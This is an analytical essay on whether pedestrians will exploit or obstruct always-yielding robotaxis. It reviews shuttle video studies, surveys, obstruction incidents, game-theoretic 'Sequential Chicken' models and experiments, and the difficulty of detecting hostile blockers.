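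The researchers used video from CityMobil2, a European project that ran small shuttles without steering wheels in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, between 2014 and 2016. The shuttles averaged 7 to 14 kilometres per hour. Onboard cameras recorded just over 23 hours of driving. The researchers counted an interaction whenever someone entered a shuttle's path within about 5 metres of it, or stopped or changed course because of it. They sorted 516 of these interactions into five types.

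| What the person did | Trikala | La Rochelle |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed in front of the shuttle | 125 | 61 |
| Passed alongside it | 85 | 140 |
| Changed course as it approached | 36 | 27 |
| Stopped to let it pass | 22 | 15 |
| "Tested" it | 3 | 2 |

People tested the shuttle in only about 1% of interactions. In Trikala, a teenage girl stuck out her leg as it approached, and two middle-aged men, on separate occasions, jumped out to see if it would stop. In La Rochelle, a middle-aged man seemed to be communicating with the shuttle's operator, and two teenage boys ran back and forth in front of it, which was the only test that came close to holding it up repeatedly.

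But 1% of interactions still amounts to a test about every five hours, as Madigan and colleagues noted, so behaviour that is rare for each car can be constant across a fleet. If 3,000 robotaxis, roughly as many as Waymo has, each spent ten hours a day on the road and were tested at that rate, there would be more than 6,000 tests a day. This estimate is probably too high for robotaxis, because the shuttles were a novelty, moved at little more than jogging speed and ran through busy town centres.

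The 186 crossings are harder to interpret. Some of these people may have relied on the shuttle to stop, but others had time to get across, and many were at marked crossings. The researchers did not film ordinary vehicles on the same routes, so the video can't show whether people cut in front of the shuttles more often than they would have in front of a slow bus.

Some pedestrians in Trikala also gave up priority they should have had, stopping for the shuttle at zebra crossings more often than expected by chance. They may have had good reason, since the shuttle did not appear to stop completely at one crossing and the trial gave it priority at junctions. The study is a poor test of Millard-Ball's model because these pedestrians couldn't count on the shuttle always yielding.

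The video also shows a more practical reason to be cautious about people who step out. The researchers identified 14 near misses, or one every 100 minutes. In one, a man jumped out at dusk when the shuttle was 2.2 metres away and less than a second from hitting him. Most of the others involved people who crossed too close or hadn't noticed the shuttle. In La Rochelle, for example, a woman with a pram had her back to it and took longer than others to move away.

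TRL, a British transport research organisation, found that pedestrians tended to give way to shuttles in a trial beside the Thames. When no shuttle was near, pedestrians walked in the middle of the shared lane or spread out across it. When one passed, they moved to the more open side by the river or stayed there. TRL cautioned that people might behave differently as they got used to the shuttles.

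Familiarity could make people test self-driving cars less often, as curiosity wears off, or more often, as they learn what the cars will do. In a 2025 experiment, 33 people repeatedly crossed a junction without traffic lights in a zone where commercial robotaxis were common, and their trust in self-driving cars rose significantly. Millard-Ball's argument starts with this kind of trust, but a person who trusts a car to stop may still let it pass.

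### What people say they would do

Deb, Strawderman and colleagues (2017), in *Development and Validation of a Questionnaire to Assess Pedestrian Receptivity*, ran an online survey of 482 people in the United States. Their 16 questions covered three themes: whether self-driving cars would make traffic safer, whether respondents would be comfortable crossing in front of one, and whether the cars would fit into existing traffic. Answers on the first two themes, but not the third, predicted whether respondents intended to cross in front of an approaching self-driving car.

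About 48% of respondents agreed that they would feel safe crossing in front of self-driving cars, and 39% disagreed. Only 24% said they would feel more comfortable doing other things while crossing, such as checking email, if the car were self-driving, and 65% disagreed.

Men, younger people and city dwellers were more receptive to self-driving cars. Pedestrians who reported more lapses of attention and more aggression towards other road users were also more confident about crossing in front of the cars. If they act on that confidence, the people most willing to step out will also be the least likely to check that the car has room to stop.

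The survey's respondents reported their feelings and intentions towards cars that most of them had probably never encountered. They also weren't asked whether they would make a car brake when it had the right of way, which is what taking advantage would mean.

*Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 998 drivers, 495 in China and 503 in South Korea, who read descriptions of 11 situations. In one, a slow car was holding them up, and they rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to overtake it on the wrong side. Some read that the other car had a human driver and others that it was automated. Overall, the drivers said they were more likely to bully the automated cars. Their general attitude to such cars explained less than 1% of the variation in these answers, so dislike of the technology can't have been the main reason.

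A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi has a car and an airbag to protect him if he misjudges it. A pedestrian doesn't, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to people on foot. It does suggest that some people will take advantage of a cautious machine even when they have nothing against it.

Later findings are mixed. Liu (2022), in *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*, describes a field experiment by Soni, Reddy and others with a "Wizard of Oz" car, which looks automated but is driven by a person. Other drivers accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of this car than in front of one they took to be human-driven. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because the drivers were acting in real traffic. But when Liu's team asked drivers how politely they would behave in nine everyday situations, their answers were about the same for automated and ordinary cars.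 An earlier study by Wong also found almost no difference, except that drivers who thought they had the right of way were more likely to keep going when the other car was automated.

### Why robotaxis have not brought cities to a halt

Robotaxi fleets have grown to thousands of cars, but the gridlock that Millard-Ball described has not followed. One possible explanation is that people automatically treat machines with the courtesy they have learned to show human drivers. That would fit the drivers' equally polite answers and the pedestrians who moved aside by the Thames. Many people may also avoid blocking a robotaxi because they would feel rude holding up any passengers inside.

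Courtesy doesn't guarantee that people won't take advantage of self-driving cars. In another of Liu's experiments, 956 people watched a video of a car braking suddenly in front of another. When the questions specified whether the car behind was automated or driven by a human, people judged the braking less harshly if that car was automated. People may become less polite to robotaxis if they come to think of them as machines with no one to offend.

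Pedestrians may also pay less attention to who is driving than Millard-Ball's argument requires. Madigan and colleagues describe an experiment by Clamann, Aubert and Cummings in which a supposedly automated vehicle displayed information for pedestrians on its front. Most pedestrians still decided whether to cross based on the vehicle's distance and speed. Someone who judges only whether the gap is long enough will treat a robotaxi much like any other car.

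Pedestrians' fear of other traffic probably does more to protect today's robotaxis from being obstructed. As long as human drivers make up most of the traffic, anyone crossing several lanes has to act as if a car might not stop. So the absence of gridlock is weak evidence against Millard-Ball's prediction, which was about cities where most cars drive themselves, not a few thousand robotaxis spread across several cities.

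Fines might deter people who no longer fear a collision. Michieli and Badia tried this in a second game, between a self-driving car and a cyclist at a zebra crossing. Riding across in front of a car that stops is worth 20 points to the cyclist. The revised game imposes a fine of 15, which reduces this to 5, but it also raises the reward for waiting when the car stops from 3 points to 15. With both changes, the cyclist always waits. If the reward had stayed at 3, riding across would still have been the better choice when the car stopped, even with the fine.

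Michieli and Badia also assume that the cyclist is always fined for riding out. In the revised game, he gains 5 points by riding out unpunished instead of waiting, so a fine of 15 deters him only if he expects to pay it more than one time in three. Police rarely catch that large a share of jaywalkers. So jaywalking laws alone can't explain why people still wait for robotaxis, though they may help maintain the habit of waiting.

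Some pedestrians who make a robotaxi stop are not taking advantage of it, though the company might count the stop as lost priority. Madigan and colleagues cite a Swedish study from 1998 in which drivers gave way at zebra crossings only 5% of the time when a pedestrian was present. People would walk out far more often in front of a car that always yielded at such a crossing, but they would only be using a right that human drivers had denied them.

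Millard-Ball is probably right that people will take priority more often in everyday traffic when cars always stop for them. They have an incentive to do so, their trust in the cars grows with experience, and drivers in a field experiment took smaller gaps in front of a car that looked automated. But no study of pedestrians has compared how often they step out in front of robotaxis and human drivers at the same place. A camera at a busy crossing would make that comparison fairly easy. Until it is made, the size of the effect is a guess, though so far it has not been large enough to stop robotaxi companies from expanding.

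The effect could still grow suddenly. A car's wait rises exponentially with the rate at which people step out, so a modest change in pedestrians' habits could go unnoticed on most streets but make the busiest ones impassable for self-driving cars.

### The record of hostile obstruction

People who obstruct a car for amusement or out of hostility are not trying to save time, so courtesy and fear of traffic in other lanes explain little of their behaviour. In *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020), Moore, Currano and colleagues at Stanford University drove a Wizard of Oz car, which looks driverless but has a hidden human driver, on public roads. They filmed several examples of griefing, from playful to aggressive, and believed this was the first public video of people griefing a driverless car. Since a human was driving, the car's driverless appearance was enough to provoke people.

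A car that appears to have no driver doesn't usually cause trouble. Madigan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the driver hid inside a car-seat costume. Pedestrians who met the car said they saw no driver, but most of them dealt with it smoothly as long as it behaved predictably.

By the end of 2018, police in Chandler, Arizona, had recorded more than 20 attacks on the self-driving cars Waymo was testing there, according to Stern's *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle*. That is roughly one a month over about two years of testing. People threw rocks at the cars, and in one case someone pointed a gun at one. None of Stern's examples from the police record involves a person standing in a car's way. The closest is a report of a cyclist swerving dangerously at a Waymo van.

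All of these cars had a backup driver at the wheel, so having a human in the car didn't deter the attackers. Stern expected more people to interfere with the cars once nobody was inside. The Chandler count can't be used to test this, because it includes no cars without drivers for comparison and no figure for how many miles Waymo drove.

In 2023, Safe Street Rebel organised a campaign in San Francisco to obstruct self-driving cars with traffic cones. Schneier (2023) discussed the tactic on his security blog that July, in *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone*. Such a campaign can cause many incidents within a few weeks and then end, so the incident rate during it would be a poor guide to an ordinary month.

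The later cases in the Marina District, Denver and Austin have little in common. Only the Austin man stopped a moving car with his body, as the man in Kyle Vogt's 2022 video had done. Both men seem to have been testing the car rather than attacking it. In the Marina District and Denver, people relied on their numbers or on equipment instead.

These cases can't show how often people obstruct self-driving cars, because the reports describe individual incidents without the number of trips or miles in which nothing happened. Incidents that make good video are also more likely to be reported. A teenager who holds up an empty robotaxi for 20 seconds and runs off is unlikely to appear in the news or a police record, and California's figures for collisions and immobilised cars wouldn't include the incident either.

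The shuttle video can't fill this gap because it is too short to measure rare events. If someone deliberately obstructed a car for several minutes once in every 1,000 hours of driving, 23 hours of video would have only about a 2% chance of including a case. At that rate, though, a fleet of 3,000 cars each driving ten hours a day would be obstructed 30 times a day. Operators can best count these cases, since their cars record their surroundings. A useful count would include every stop that someone deliberately caused, however short, along with the length of the delay and the hours driven. It would also separate people who only crossed early from those who stayed or came back.

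Hostile obstruction does happen, and attacks on self-driving cars go back at least to 2018. There are few public cases relative to the size of the fleets, so long obstructions are unlikely to be routine for robotaxis. These cases provide very little evidence about how common short obstructions are. A low average is also compatible with serious trouble in one place, such as the repeated trapping of cars in Denver.

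## Could a car make pedestrians give way by not always yielding?

Pedestrians wait for human drivers partly because a few drivers might not stop. Charles Fox, a robotics researcher at the University of Lincoln, and his colleagues have studied whether software could deliberately create the same doubt. The car would yield nearly every time but occasionally keep going, so pedestrians could never be sure it would stop. This would be a credible threat, meaning one that pedestrians believe the car will carry out at least sometimes.

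Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, turned the idea into a game called Sequential Chicken, in which a car and a pedestrian meet where no sign or signal gives either priority. They found that if each side can show its intentions only through its position, the best strategies for both must leave some chance of a collision.

### One meeting, one decision

In a simplified version with a single decision, a car and a pedestrian are heading for the same spot, and each chooses at the same moment to go FAST or SLOW. Going SLOW takes d seconds longer. If both go FAST, they collide and each loses U, the crash penalty.

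| | Car SLOW | Car FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian SLOW | Both lose d | Pedestrian loses d, car loses nothing |
| Pedestrian FAST | Car loses d, pedestrian loses nothing | Both lose U |

All losses are measured in seconds. U is the delay that someone would accept to avoid the collision, so neither time nor injury needs a monetary value.

Two outcomes are stable for the same reason as in ordinary chicken: one side always goes first and the other always gives way. In a third, both sides act at random. Suppose the car goes FAST with probability q. Going SLOW costs the pedestrian d for certain, while going FAST costs her qU on average. If qU is less than d she should always go FAST, and if it is more she should always go SLOW. She is indifferent only when

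q = d/U

The same calculation applies to the car, so the pedestrian also goes FAST with probability d/U. Neither side can then do better by changing its own probability, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call it mixed because each side chooses between its two actions at random.

If yielding delays a side by 2 seconds and the crash penalty is 100 seconds, each side goes FAST in 2% of meetings. Both go FAST and collide in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of meetings, or one in 2,500. With a crash penalty of a million seconds, each side goes FAST in two meetings per million, and they collide in four meetings per trillion.

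These collision rates are so low because the single-decision version treats the encounter as over once both sides choose SLOW. In reality, a car and a pedestrian that both slow down still have to settle who goes first.

### The game turn by turn

Sequential Chicken deals with this by giving both sides repeated turns. It divides their paths, which cross at right angles, into squares. The car starts y squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian x squares from it. On each turn, both move at the same time, one square for SLOW or two for FAST. They can't stop, swerve or signal. If they are level and choose the same speed, they stay level and face the same problem closer to the crossing point. If only one goes SLOW, the other passes first.

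The value of a position, v(y, x), is what each side can expect to lose from there if both play as well as possible. It depends on the four positions that can come next.

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Car SLOW | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Car FAST | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

This is another two-by-two game, except that most of its outcomes are further games. Because both sides always move forward, every chain of games ends with someone getting through or with a crash. The values of those endings are known, so a computer can work backwards from them to the starting squares.

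A simplified version shows what the solution looks like. Suppose the two sides are level and have n turns left in which to break the tie, each SLOW costs c seconds, and they crash if they are still level after the last turn. Let Vₙ be each side's average loss with n turns left, so that V₀ = U. Going SLOW costs c, plus Vₙ₋₁ if the other side also goes SLOW. Going FAST costs Vₙ₋₁ if the other side also goes FAST, and nothing otherwise. The two are equal when the other side goes SLOW with probability

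p = 1/2 − c/(2Vₙ₋₁)

and the average loss is then

Vₙ = c + (U − c)/2ⁿ

With c = 2 and U = 100, the chance of going SLOW rises as the two sides approach each other.

| Turns left | Chance that each side goes SLOW |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 1 | 49% |

The full model has the same pattern, with the probability of yielding rising towards one half. In the simplified version, about 0.8% of meetings stay tied for all ten turns and end in a crash. Starting further apart hardly reduces the chance of a crash, which stays at about 0.7% however many turns the two sides have.

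The formula also shows that the car does no better by sometimes refusing to yield. A car that always yields loses 2 seconds per meeting. A car that plays the ten-turn game loses about 1.3 seconds in delays, and its 0.8% risk of a crash, counted as a 100-second loss, adds an expected 0.8 seconds, for a total of about 2.1. The two totals are close because a side that mixes two actions must expect the same loss from both.

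Camara and Fox are right that such a car would make progress, since it would go first about half the time. But with the values the model assigns to risk and time, the extra risk cancels out the time saved. To benefit overall, the car would need pedestrians to yield more often than they do in this equilibrium, for example because its fleet had a reputation for not stopping.

### When a crash costs one side more

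So far both sides have had the same crash penalty, but a collision usually hurts the pedestrian much more than the car. Fox's group has described the effect differently in two papers. According to Camara and Fox's 2022 review, the weaker side yields more often. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, write that the stronger side yields less often and the weaker side yields as often as before.

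Neither description fits the mixed equilibrium of the single-decision game, where raising the pedestrian's crash penalty makes the car more cautious and leaves the pedestrian's behaviour unchanged. Each side's probability of going FAST has to make the *other* side indifferent between its options. If the pedestrian's penalty rises to 1,000 seconds while the car's stays at 100, the car goes FAST with probability 2/1,000, or 0.2%, and the pedestrian still does so with probability 2/100, or 2%.

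The method for selecting an equilibrium explains the 2022 description. Camara, Cosar and colleagues explain in *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction* that the method first discards lopsided equilibria where possible and gives equal weight to those that remain. It then simulates repeated play, in which each side makes its best reply to the other's average behaviour so far, until the play settles. The first step leaves only the mixed equilibrium when the penalties are equal, but when they are unequal all three equilibria are lopsided, so it keeps them all.

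In the example, each side therefore starts by expecting the other to go FAST about a third of the time, and both go SLOW. Each time they do, these expectations fall. Going FAST becomes worthwhile for the car once it expects the pedestrian to do so less than 2% of the time, but the pedestrian's threshold is 0.2%. Because it has less to lose, the car reaches its threshold first and goes FAST from then on, and the pedestrian always gives way.

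A robotaxi may not be the side with less to lose. A collision barely damages the car, but it could lead to a lawsuit or the loss of the operator's permit. If the operator also counts the pedestrian's injury as its own loss, the two sides' penalties may be about equal. The car wins in this example only because it never yields, which is a much larger threat than the occasional refusal that Fox and colleagues had in mind.

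### From a board game to virtual reality

The model doesn't specify how much people want to avoid a crash. Fox's group has tried to measure this by recording people's choices and finding the crash penalty that best reproduces them.

Camara, Romano and colleagues began with a board game in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (2018). Sixteen people played in pairs, each starting ten squares from the crossing point. On every turn, both players secretly picked a card marked 1 or 2, then revealed it and moved that many squares. In three games, they had to imagine that they were commuting. In three more, the first to cross won two chocolates and the second won one, but neither got any if they collided. Players collided more often in the chocolate games. In both sets, the best fit to the players' choices gave a crash almost no weight compared with lost time.

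In *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, nine pairs next played on foot, again with cards, on a grid of 40-centimetre squares drawn on the floor while a laser scanner tracked them. They acted as if a crash were about as bad as a delay of two thirds of a turn, or about 1.3 seconds, since each turn took roughly two seconds. The best fit treated 11% of their moves as random mistakes, which Camara and colleagues considered a low rate for a psychological model.

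*Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles* (Camara, Cosar and colleagues, 2020) dropped the cards and had people walk naturally from six metres away. Tracking errors left only 14 usable games from six pairs. Participants now behaved as if a crash was about as bad as losing half a turn, which was less than a twentieth of a second because the researchers had cut the recordings into turns of 0.09 seconds. This probably happened because bumping into a colleague in a laboratory is harmless and the participants were trying to win, not because people would generally rather bump into each other than slow down for an instant.

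In *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle*, Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021) used virtual reality so that they could include a dangerous car. They asked people in headsets to cross a road as they would in everyday life. A virtual car approached from 40 metres away, playing Sequential Chicken at either 30 or 15 kilometres per hour. The participants did not know that it was automated. In the first experiment, 11 people crossed ahead of the car in only 6 of 55 encounters. In the second, nine people crossed ahead of it in 12 of 130. The third was set in a park, where six people crossed ahead of a small vehicle that slowed to 4 kilometres per hour in 30 of 88 encounters.

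In all three experiments, the best fit put the crash penalty at 330 units and the value of time at zero. Camara and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not distinguish 330 from infinity, so the fit doesn't show that participants considered a crash as bad as losing 330 seconds. Most participants slowed down soon after they saw the car, and people who give way at once behave the same whether the penalty is large or infinite. The model also fitted less well than it had in the laboratory and treated 32% of moves in the second experiment as mistakes.

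The difference between the second and third experiments is more informative. People crossed ahead of the vehicle almost four times as often when it slowed to walking pace. They could see that they had more time to cross, so they didn't have to guess whether it would stop for them.

### The first test with a real vehicle

In April 2026, Soni and Fox reported the first test of Sequential Chicken with people and a real self-driving vehicle. They used OpenPodcar2, a small one-person research vehicle. Its controller estimated when the vehicle and the pedestrian would reach the point where their paths crossed. If one would be clear before the other arrived, the vehicle drove on as planned. Otherwise, the controller chose FAST or SLOW (half speed) at random every half second, using the model's probabilities. It counted a crash as equal to a 100-second delay and kept no record of earlier decisions.

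To meet safety rules, the vehicle's firmware limited it to 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking speed. The researchers slowed the pedestrians too, by telling them to take small steps and put one foot on each floor tile. The software removed pedestrians from the depth images so they would not disturb its mapping, but this also hid them from the standard systems that stop a robot before it hits something. The researchers therefore relied on a passenger who held down a handle throughout and could stop the vehicle by letting go.

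Each of the 27 participants made 20 crossings, which took a minute or two each. They were told that the vehicle, like a human driver, would change its speed either to let them pass or to try to pass in front of them. If the passenger had to stop the vehicle to keep a participant safe, that participant would count as "dead" and fail the crossing.

Of the 5,773 data points, 572 were contested states. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. The pedestrian immediately slowed down in 150 contested states (26%). When the vehicle didn't yield, the chance that the pedestrian had yielded by a given distance from the crossing point rose from about zero at 4 metres to nearly one close to the crossing, much as it did in the model. The model fit best with a crash penalty of 3 seconds.

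After each crossing, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if she had lost. This produced plenty of close contests, but it also pushed the results towards an even split. The vehicle's 43% win rate therefore doesn't show how often a robotaxi with this controller would win on a real street.

A bigger weakness is that the vehicle played Sequential Chicken with every participant. Soni and Fox had no comparison group facing a vehicle that always yielded, so the experiment can't show that the threat made people give way more often. People might slow down as they get close to any moving machine. The results show only that the model can describe how people yielded under these conditions.

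### What a penalty of three seconds could mean

Soni and Fox say they would expect a real collision to be worth millions of seconds, and they offer several explanations for a figure as low as three. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, so it was unlikely to hurt anyone, and the participants knew that the passenger could stop it. The crash squares also covered near misses, so the penalty may partly reflect discomfort at having a vehicle come too close.

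If people felt safe because of the slow speed and the passenger, the figure doesn't show how they would treat a robotaxi that could injure them. If they were avoiding discomfort, a robotaxi might be able to influence them without endangering them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would use a vehicle that passed at different distances but was always equally harmless, so that only discomfort varied.

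The measurement method also makes the figure less precise than it looks. In the simplified game, doubling the crash penalty makes people start to yield about one turn sooner. Raising the penalty from 3 seconds to 100 takes about five doublings, and raising it from 100 to a million takes about 13 more. A small change in when people slow down could therefore double or halve the estimated penalty.

The fit also assumes that the pedestrian and the vehicle shared a crash penalty and both knew it. In fact, the vehicle used a penalty of 100 seconds, while the pedestrians behaved as if it were 3 seconds. Soni and Fox acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that later versions could adjust the controller to the people it meets.

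### Do people play the equilibrium?

Even with the right penalty, the model's odds are useful only if people respond to them roughly as it assumes. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, tested this assumption by linking a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator at the University of Leeds. In each of 32 pairs, a driver and a pedestrian met 40 times, with the car three to seven seconds away. Both had to imagine they were late for an important meeting but wanted to stay safe.

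Their behaviour did not match the Nash equilibrium. A model allowing for limited reasoning predicted who would go first with about 70% less error than the baseline at marked crossings, and 67% less at unmarked ones. The baseline was a different one-shot game, so the study did not directly test Sequential Chicken, but the result counts against the principle behind it. Two of the researchers, Natasha Merat and Gustav Markkula, had helped to create Sequential Chicken.

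Dang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality*, make a similar criticism and propose an alternative in which people usually, but not always, take the better option. With two options, the chance of taking the worse one is

1/(1 + e^(λΔ))

where Δ is how much worse it is and λ is how consistently the person takes the better option. If λΔ is 3, the person makes the wrong choice about 5% of the time. Dang and colleagues' car estimates λ from the behaviour of the person in front of it and adapts.

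This is a serious problem for a car that relies on threats. A perfectly rational pedestrian would step back as soon as the risk outweighed the time she would save, but a real one may have misjudged the car's speed or not seen it at all. She then still faces the risk that the car won't yield, even though the threat doesn't influence her.

Pedestrians may also hesitate when the car makes no deliberate threat. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026), pedestrians gave way to automated vehicles in 77.5% of encounters at some combinations of starting speeds, a higher rate than with human drivers. The study suggests they may have been unsure how the vehicles would respond. If so, the effect will probably fade as people learn that the cars stop.

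### Someone who wants the car to stop

In Sequential Chicken, both sides want to get past, but a blocker doesn't. He may be happy to stand still, which isn't an option in the model, and he gains from the delay that the car is trying to avoid.

In Soni and Fox's experiment, the passenger made three emergency stops in 540 crossings. The three participants involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing whether the passenger would stop the vehicle, and that they wouldn't have been so aggressive without this safeguard. A robotaxi that always stops gives every pedestrian the same assurance.

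Many self-driving cars have a low-level system that halts them for any nearby obstruction. Even if a game-playing planner chose to go FAST, this system would stop the car, and blockers would soon learn to expect that. To make the threat of not yielding credible, engineers would have to weaken the system that protects people when the planner is wrong.

Suppose cars did not always yield. Let b be what the blocker gains by holding up the car and U the harm he would suffer in a collision, both measured in seconds, and let q be his estimate of the chance that the car will hit him. He faces the same trade-off as a pedestrian deciding whether to step out, so he leaves only if q is greater than b/(b + U), which is very close to b/U when U is much larger than b.

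If stopping the car is worth a minute to him and being hit is as bad for him as losing a million seconds, the threshold is 60/1,000,000, or 6 in 100,000. To carry out that threat, the car would have to hit about six people in every 100,000 confrontations in which the person refused to move. A fleet facing 30 deliberate obstructions a day would face about 11,000 a year. If nobody moved, its cars would hit someone about every 18 months.

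Many blockers would move if they believed the threat, but at these odds they have little reason to believe it. Even if every blocker refused to move, there would be a 55% chance of no collision in 10,000 confrontations. Nobody could learn the risk by watching the cars or stepping in front of them a few times. The operator would have to announce that its cars sometimes drive into people, or wait for a collision to make the news.

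The threshold also depends heavily on both numbers. A million seconds is less than 12 days, but someone who expected to be killed would expect to lose 40 years, and he would leave if he thought the risk was above about 5 in 100 million. However, a car that has already stopped can only start again slowly, so he may expect no more than a bruise. If he valued that at an hour, the car would have to hit him about 1.6% of the time to make him leave. A robber might gain much more than a prankster. If robbing the passenger were worth a day of his time, he would stay unless the risk exceeded about 8%, even with a crash penalty of a million seconds.

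No single level of risk works for every pedestrian. Someone who would save two seconds by crossing first gives way when the risk exceeds two in a million, but a prankster gives way only when it is 30 times as high. If the car can't tell them apart, it has to expose ordinary pedestrians to the higher risk in order to deter pranksters.

The blocker may still refuse to move. Waiting would then delay the car by a few minutes, while driving on could injure him and leave the operator far worse off. An operator that decided case by case would always wait, so the threat works only if the software commits the car in advance to driving on. Millard-Ball's sociopath wins at chicken because he really would not swerve, and a robotaxi could copy him only if someone had deliberately programmed it to.

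### Many small penalties instead of a few collisions

Camara and Fox call a car that must occasionally cause a crash an "undesirable and unethical solution". They argue that the game requires only some penalty for the pedestrian, which need not be a collision. A designer can replace a rare crash with a milder penalty that happens more often. The penalties they discuss include the discomfort of having a car come too close, a blast of the horn and a jet of water.

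A simple calculation supports the idea that a car could make ordinary pedestrians give way by not always yielding. If a penalty is as bad as losing u seconds and the car imposes it with probability q, someone who would save d seconds by going first gives way when qu is greater than d. A penalty as bad as losing 3 seconds, the value from Soni and Fox's experiment, would deter a person who wanted to save 2 seconds if the car imposed it more than two thirds of the time. The penalty wouldn't need to hurt anyone, but the experiment didn't separate discomfort from fear of a collision, so using its 3 seconds for discomfort alone is a guess.

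The same penalty can't deter a blocker who gains a minute, because its probability would have to be 60/3, or 20, and no probability can exceed 1. A single penalty worth less than b will never make him leave, however certain it is. The car would have to impose it about 20 times a minute for as long as he stayed. Discomfort is hard to repeat this way, because a car already close to someone soon has no room to come closer without touching him.

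The penalty's effect would also depend on why people step in front of the car. A curious tester might leave after seeing what the car does. Someone who enjoys provoking it may find the horn part of the fun, so that the penalty adds to b instead of offsetting it, and a protester may welcome the attention. Small penalties could therefore discourage people who step out to save time, but they are unlikely to deter a determined blocker. They would have the least effect on a robber, because what he stands to gain far outweighs a few seconds of discomfort.

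## Can a car tell a hostile pedestrian from an ordinary one?

A penalty strong enough to make a determined blocker move would be far too harsh for someone who only wants to cross the road, so a car would have to tell the two apart before using one. Its sensors can detect positions, movements and postures but not motives, and everything a blocker typically does can have an innocent explanation.

| What the sensors detect | Why a blocker might do it | Why someone else might do it |
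|---|---|---|
| Stepping back into the road as the car sets off | To stop it again | She dropped something or lost her nerve halfway across |
| Standing still and facing the car | To hold it there | He is waiting for it to go first |
| Following the car | To get in front of it again, as in Austin | She left her phone on the back seat |
| Touching the car | To provoke or damage it | He is blind and is feeling his way around it |
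| Waving or raising a hand | To mock it | She is warning of a hazard or directing traffic |

Robotaxis are a particularly difficult case, because their customers also walk up to them, run after them and pull at their doors.

In 2022, Camara and Fox wrote that software could often recognise a person's pose and head direction, but that hand gestures, age and distraction were still hard to detect. Such software has improved since, but even if it recognised every raised hand, it would still have to infer what each gesture meant.

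### What the Leeds study measured

The most detailed attempt to list useful cues is *Filtration analysis of pedestrian-vehicle interactions for autonomous vehicle control* (Camara, Giles and colleagues, 2018). It covers 204 encounters between pedestrians and human-driven vehicles at a junction without traffic lights near the University of Leeds. One observer watched the driver and another watched the pedestrian, each describing aloud what they saw. They noted which of 74 features were present. Twelve described the setting and the people, such as the weather and the pedestrian's apparent age. The other 62 were events, such as a turn of the head or a step off the kerb.

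The researchers then calculated how the chance that the pedestrian would go first changed as each feature appeared. Before any evidence, it was 36%. Each feature has a value λ between 0 and 1, and values above one half favour the pedestrian. If the current estimate is p, the new one is

pλ/(pλ + (1 − p)(1 − λ))

If a pedestrian appears to be over 60 (λ = 0.875), the estimate rises from 36% to 80%. If she then looks at the approaching vehicle (λ = 0.313), it falls to 64%.

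The estimates varied widely at first and settled after about five to ten steps. In their later review, Camara and Fox recommend that a self-driving car drive normally until it has observed about 7 to 10 of the 74 features, and only then speed up or slow down to negotiate with the pedestrian. Each step is one observed feature, not a fixed length of time, so the study doesn't show whether a car could collect enough of them in time. The advice can't apply to emergency braking, which has to start as soon as someone is in the way.

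The same team tried to predict whether the pedestrian or the vehicle would go first in *Predicting pedestrian road-crossing assertiveness for autonomous vehicle control* (Camara, Giles and colleagues, 2018). On encounters set aside for testing, their best model was right up to 92% of the time, and a second model, a decision tree, was right only 58% of the time. Always predicting that the vehicle would go first would have been right 62% of the time across the whole dataset. However, several of the best predictors were part of the outcome itself, such as a pedestrian speeding up while crossing or stepping back onto the pavement. The researchers acknowledge that cues from the end of an encounter come too late to be of much use.

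Some of the values also depend on very few people. Every pedestrian who appeared to be over 60 went first, but the published figures imply there were only three. A pedestrian raising a hand in front has a λ of 0.778, the value the method would produce from a single encounter.

The study measured who went first, not whether anyone was hostile, which is its biggest limitation for recognising blockers. One of its features, stepping into the road and stopping, is close to what a blocker does. At Leeds, this feature lowered the estimated chance that the pedestrian would go first from 36% to 30%. Software that learned from these encounters would therefore treat a blocker's first move as weak evidence that he was about to give way.

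### What later research adds

The survey *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018) noted that people might step in front of self-driving cars to interrupt them, as they do with robots in shopping malls, and that it would help to know a pedestrian's true intention. But research on pedestrian intention has mostly examined whether and when a person will cross. The 2026 studies of how pedestrians avoid crashes and how they play Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle also measured who gave way. Three people tested that vehicle on purpose, which the researchers knew only because the three said so afterwards.

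None of these studies measured how accurately a car could recognise a blocker, and there are too few public examples to measure this. The CityMobil2 shuttle video contains only five deliberate tests. A detector that recognised all five might still miss almost half of such people in general, because a detector that catches only 55% has about a 5% chance of catching all five.

### Why most alarms would be false

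A detector could be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet stops for people 100,000 times and that one stop in 1,000 is for a hostile person. The detector catches 95% of the hostile people and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

If 100 of every 100,000 pedestrians were hostile, a detector that flags 95% of hostile pedestrians and 1% of the others would flag 95 hostile people and 999 ordinary ones. Only about 9% of the 1,094 people flagged would be hostile. The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because ordinary pedestrians are so much more common.

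The result depends heavily on how common hostility is. If one stop in 100 were hostile, close to the share of tests in the shuttle video, about half of the flagged stops would be hostile. In the original example, halving the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise the hostile share of flagged stops only from 9% to 16%.

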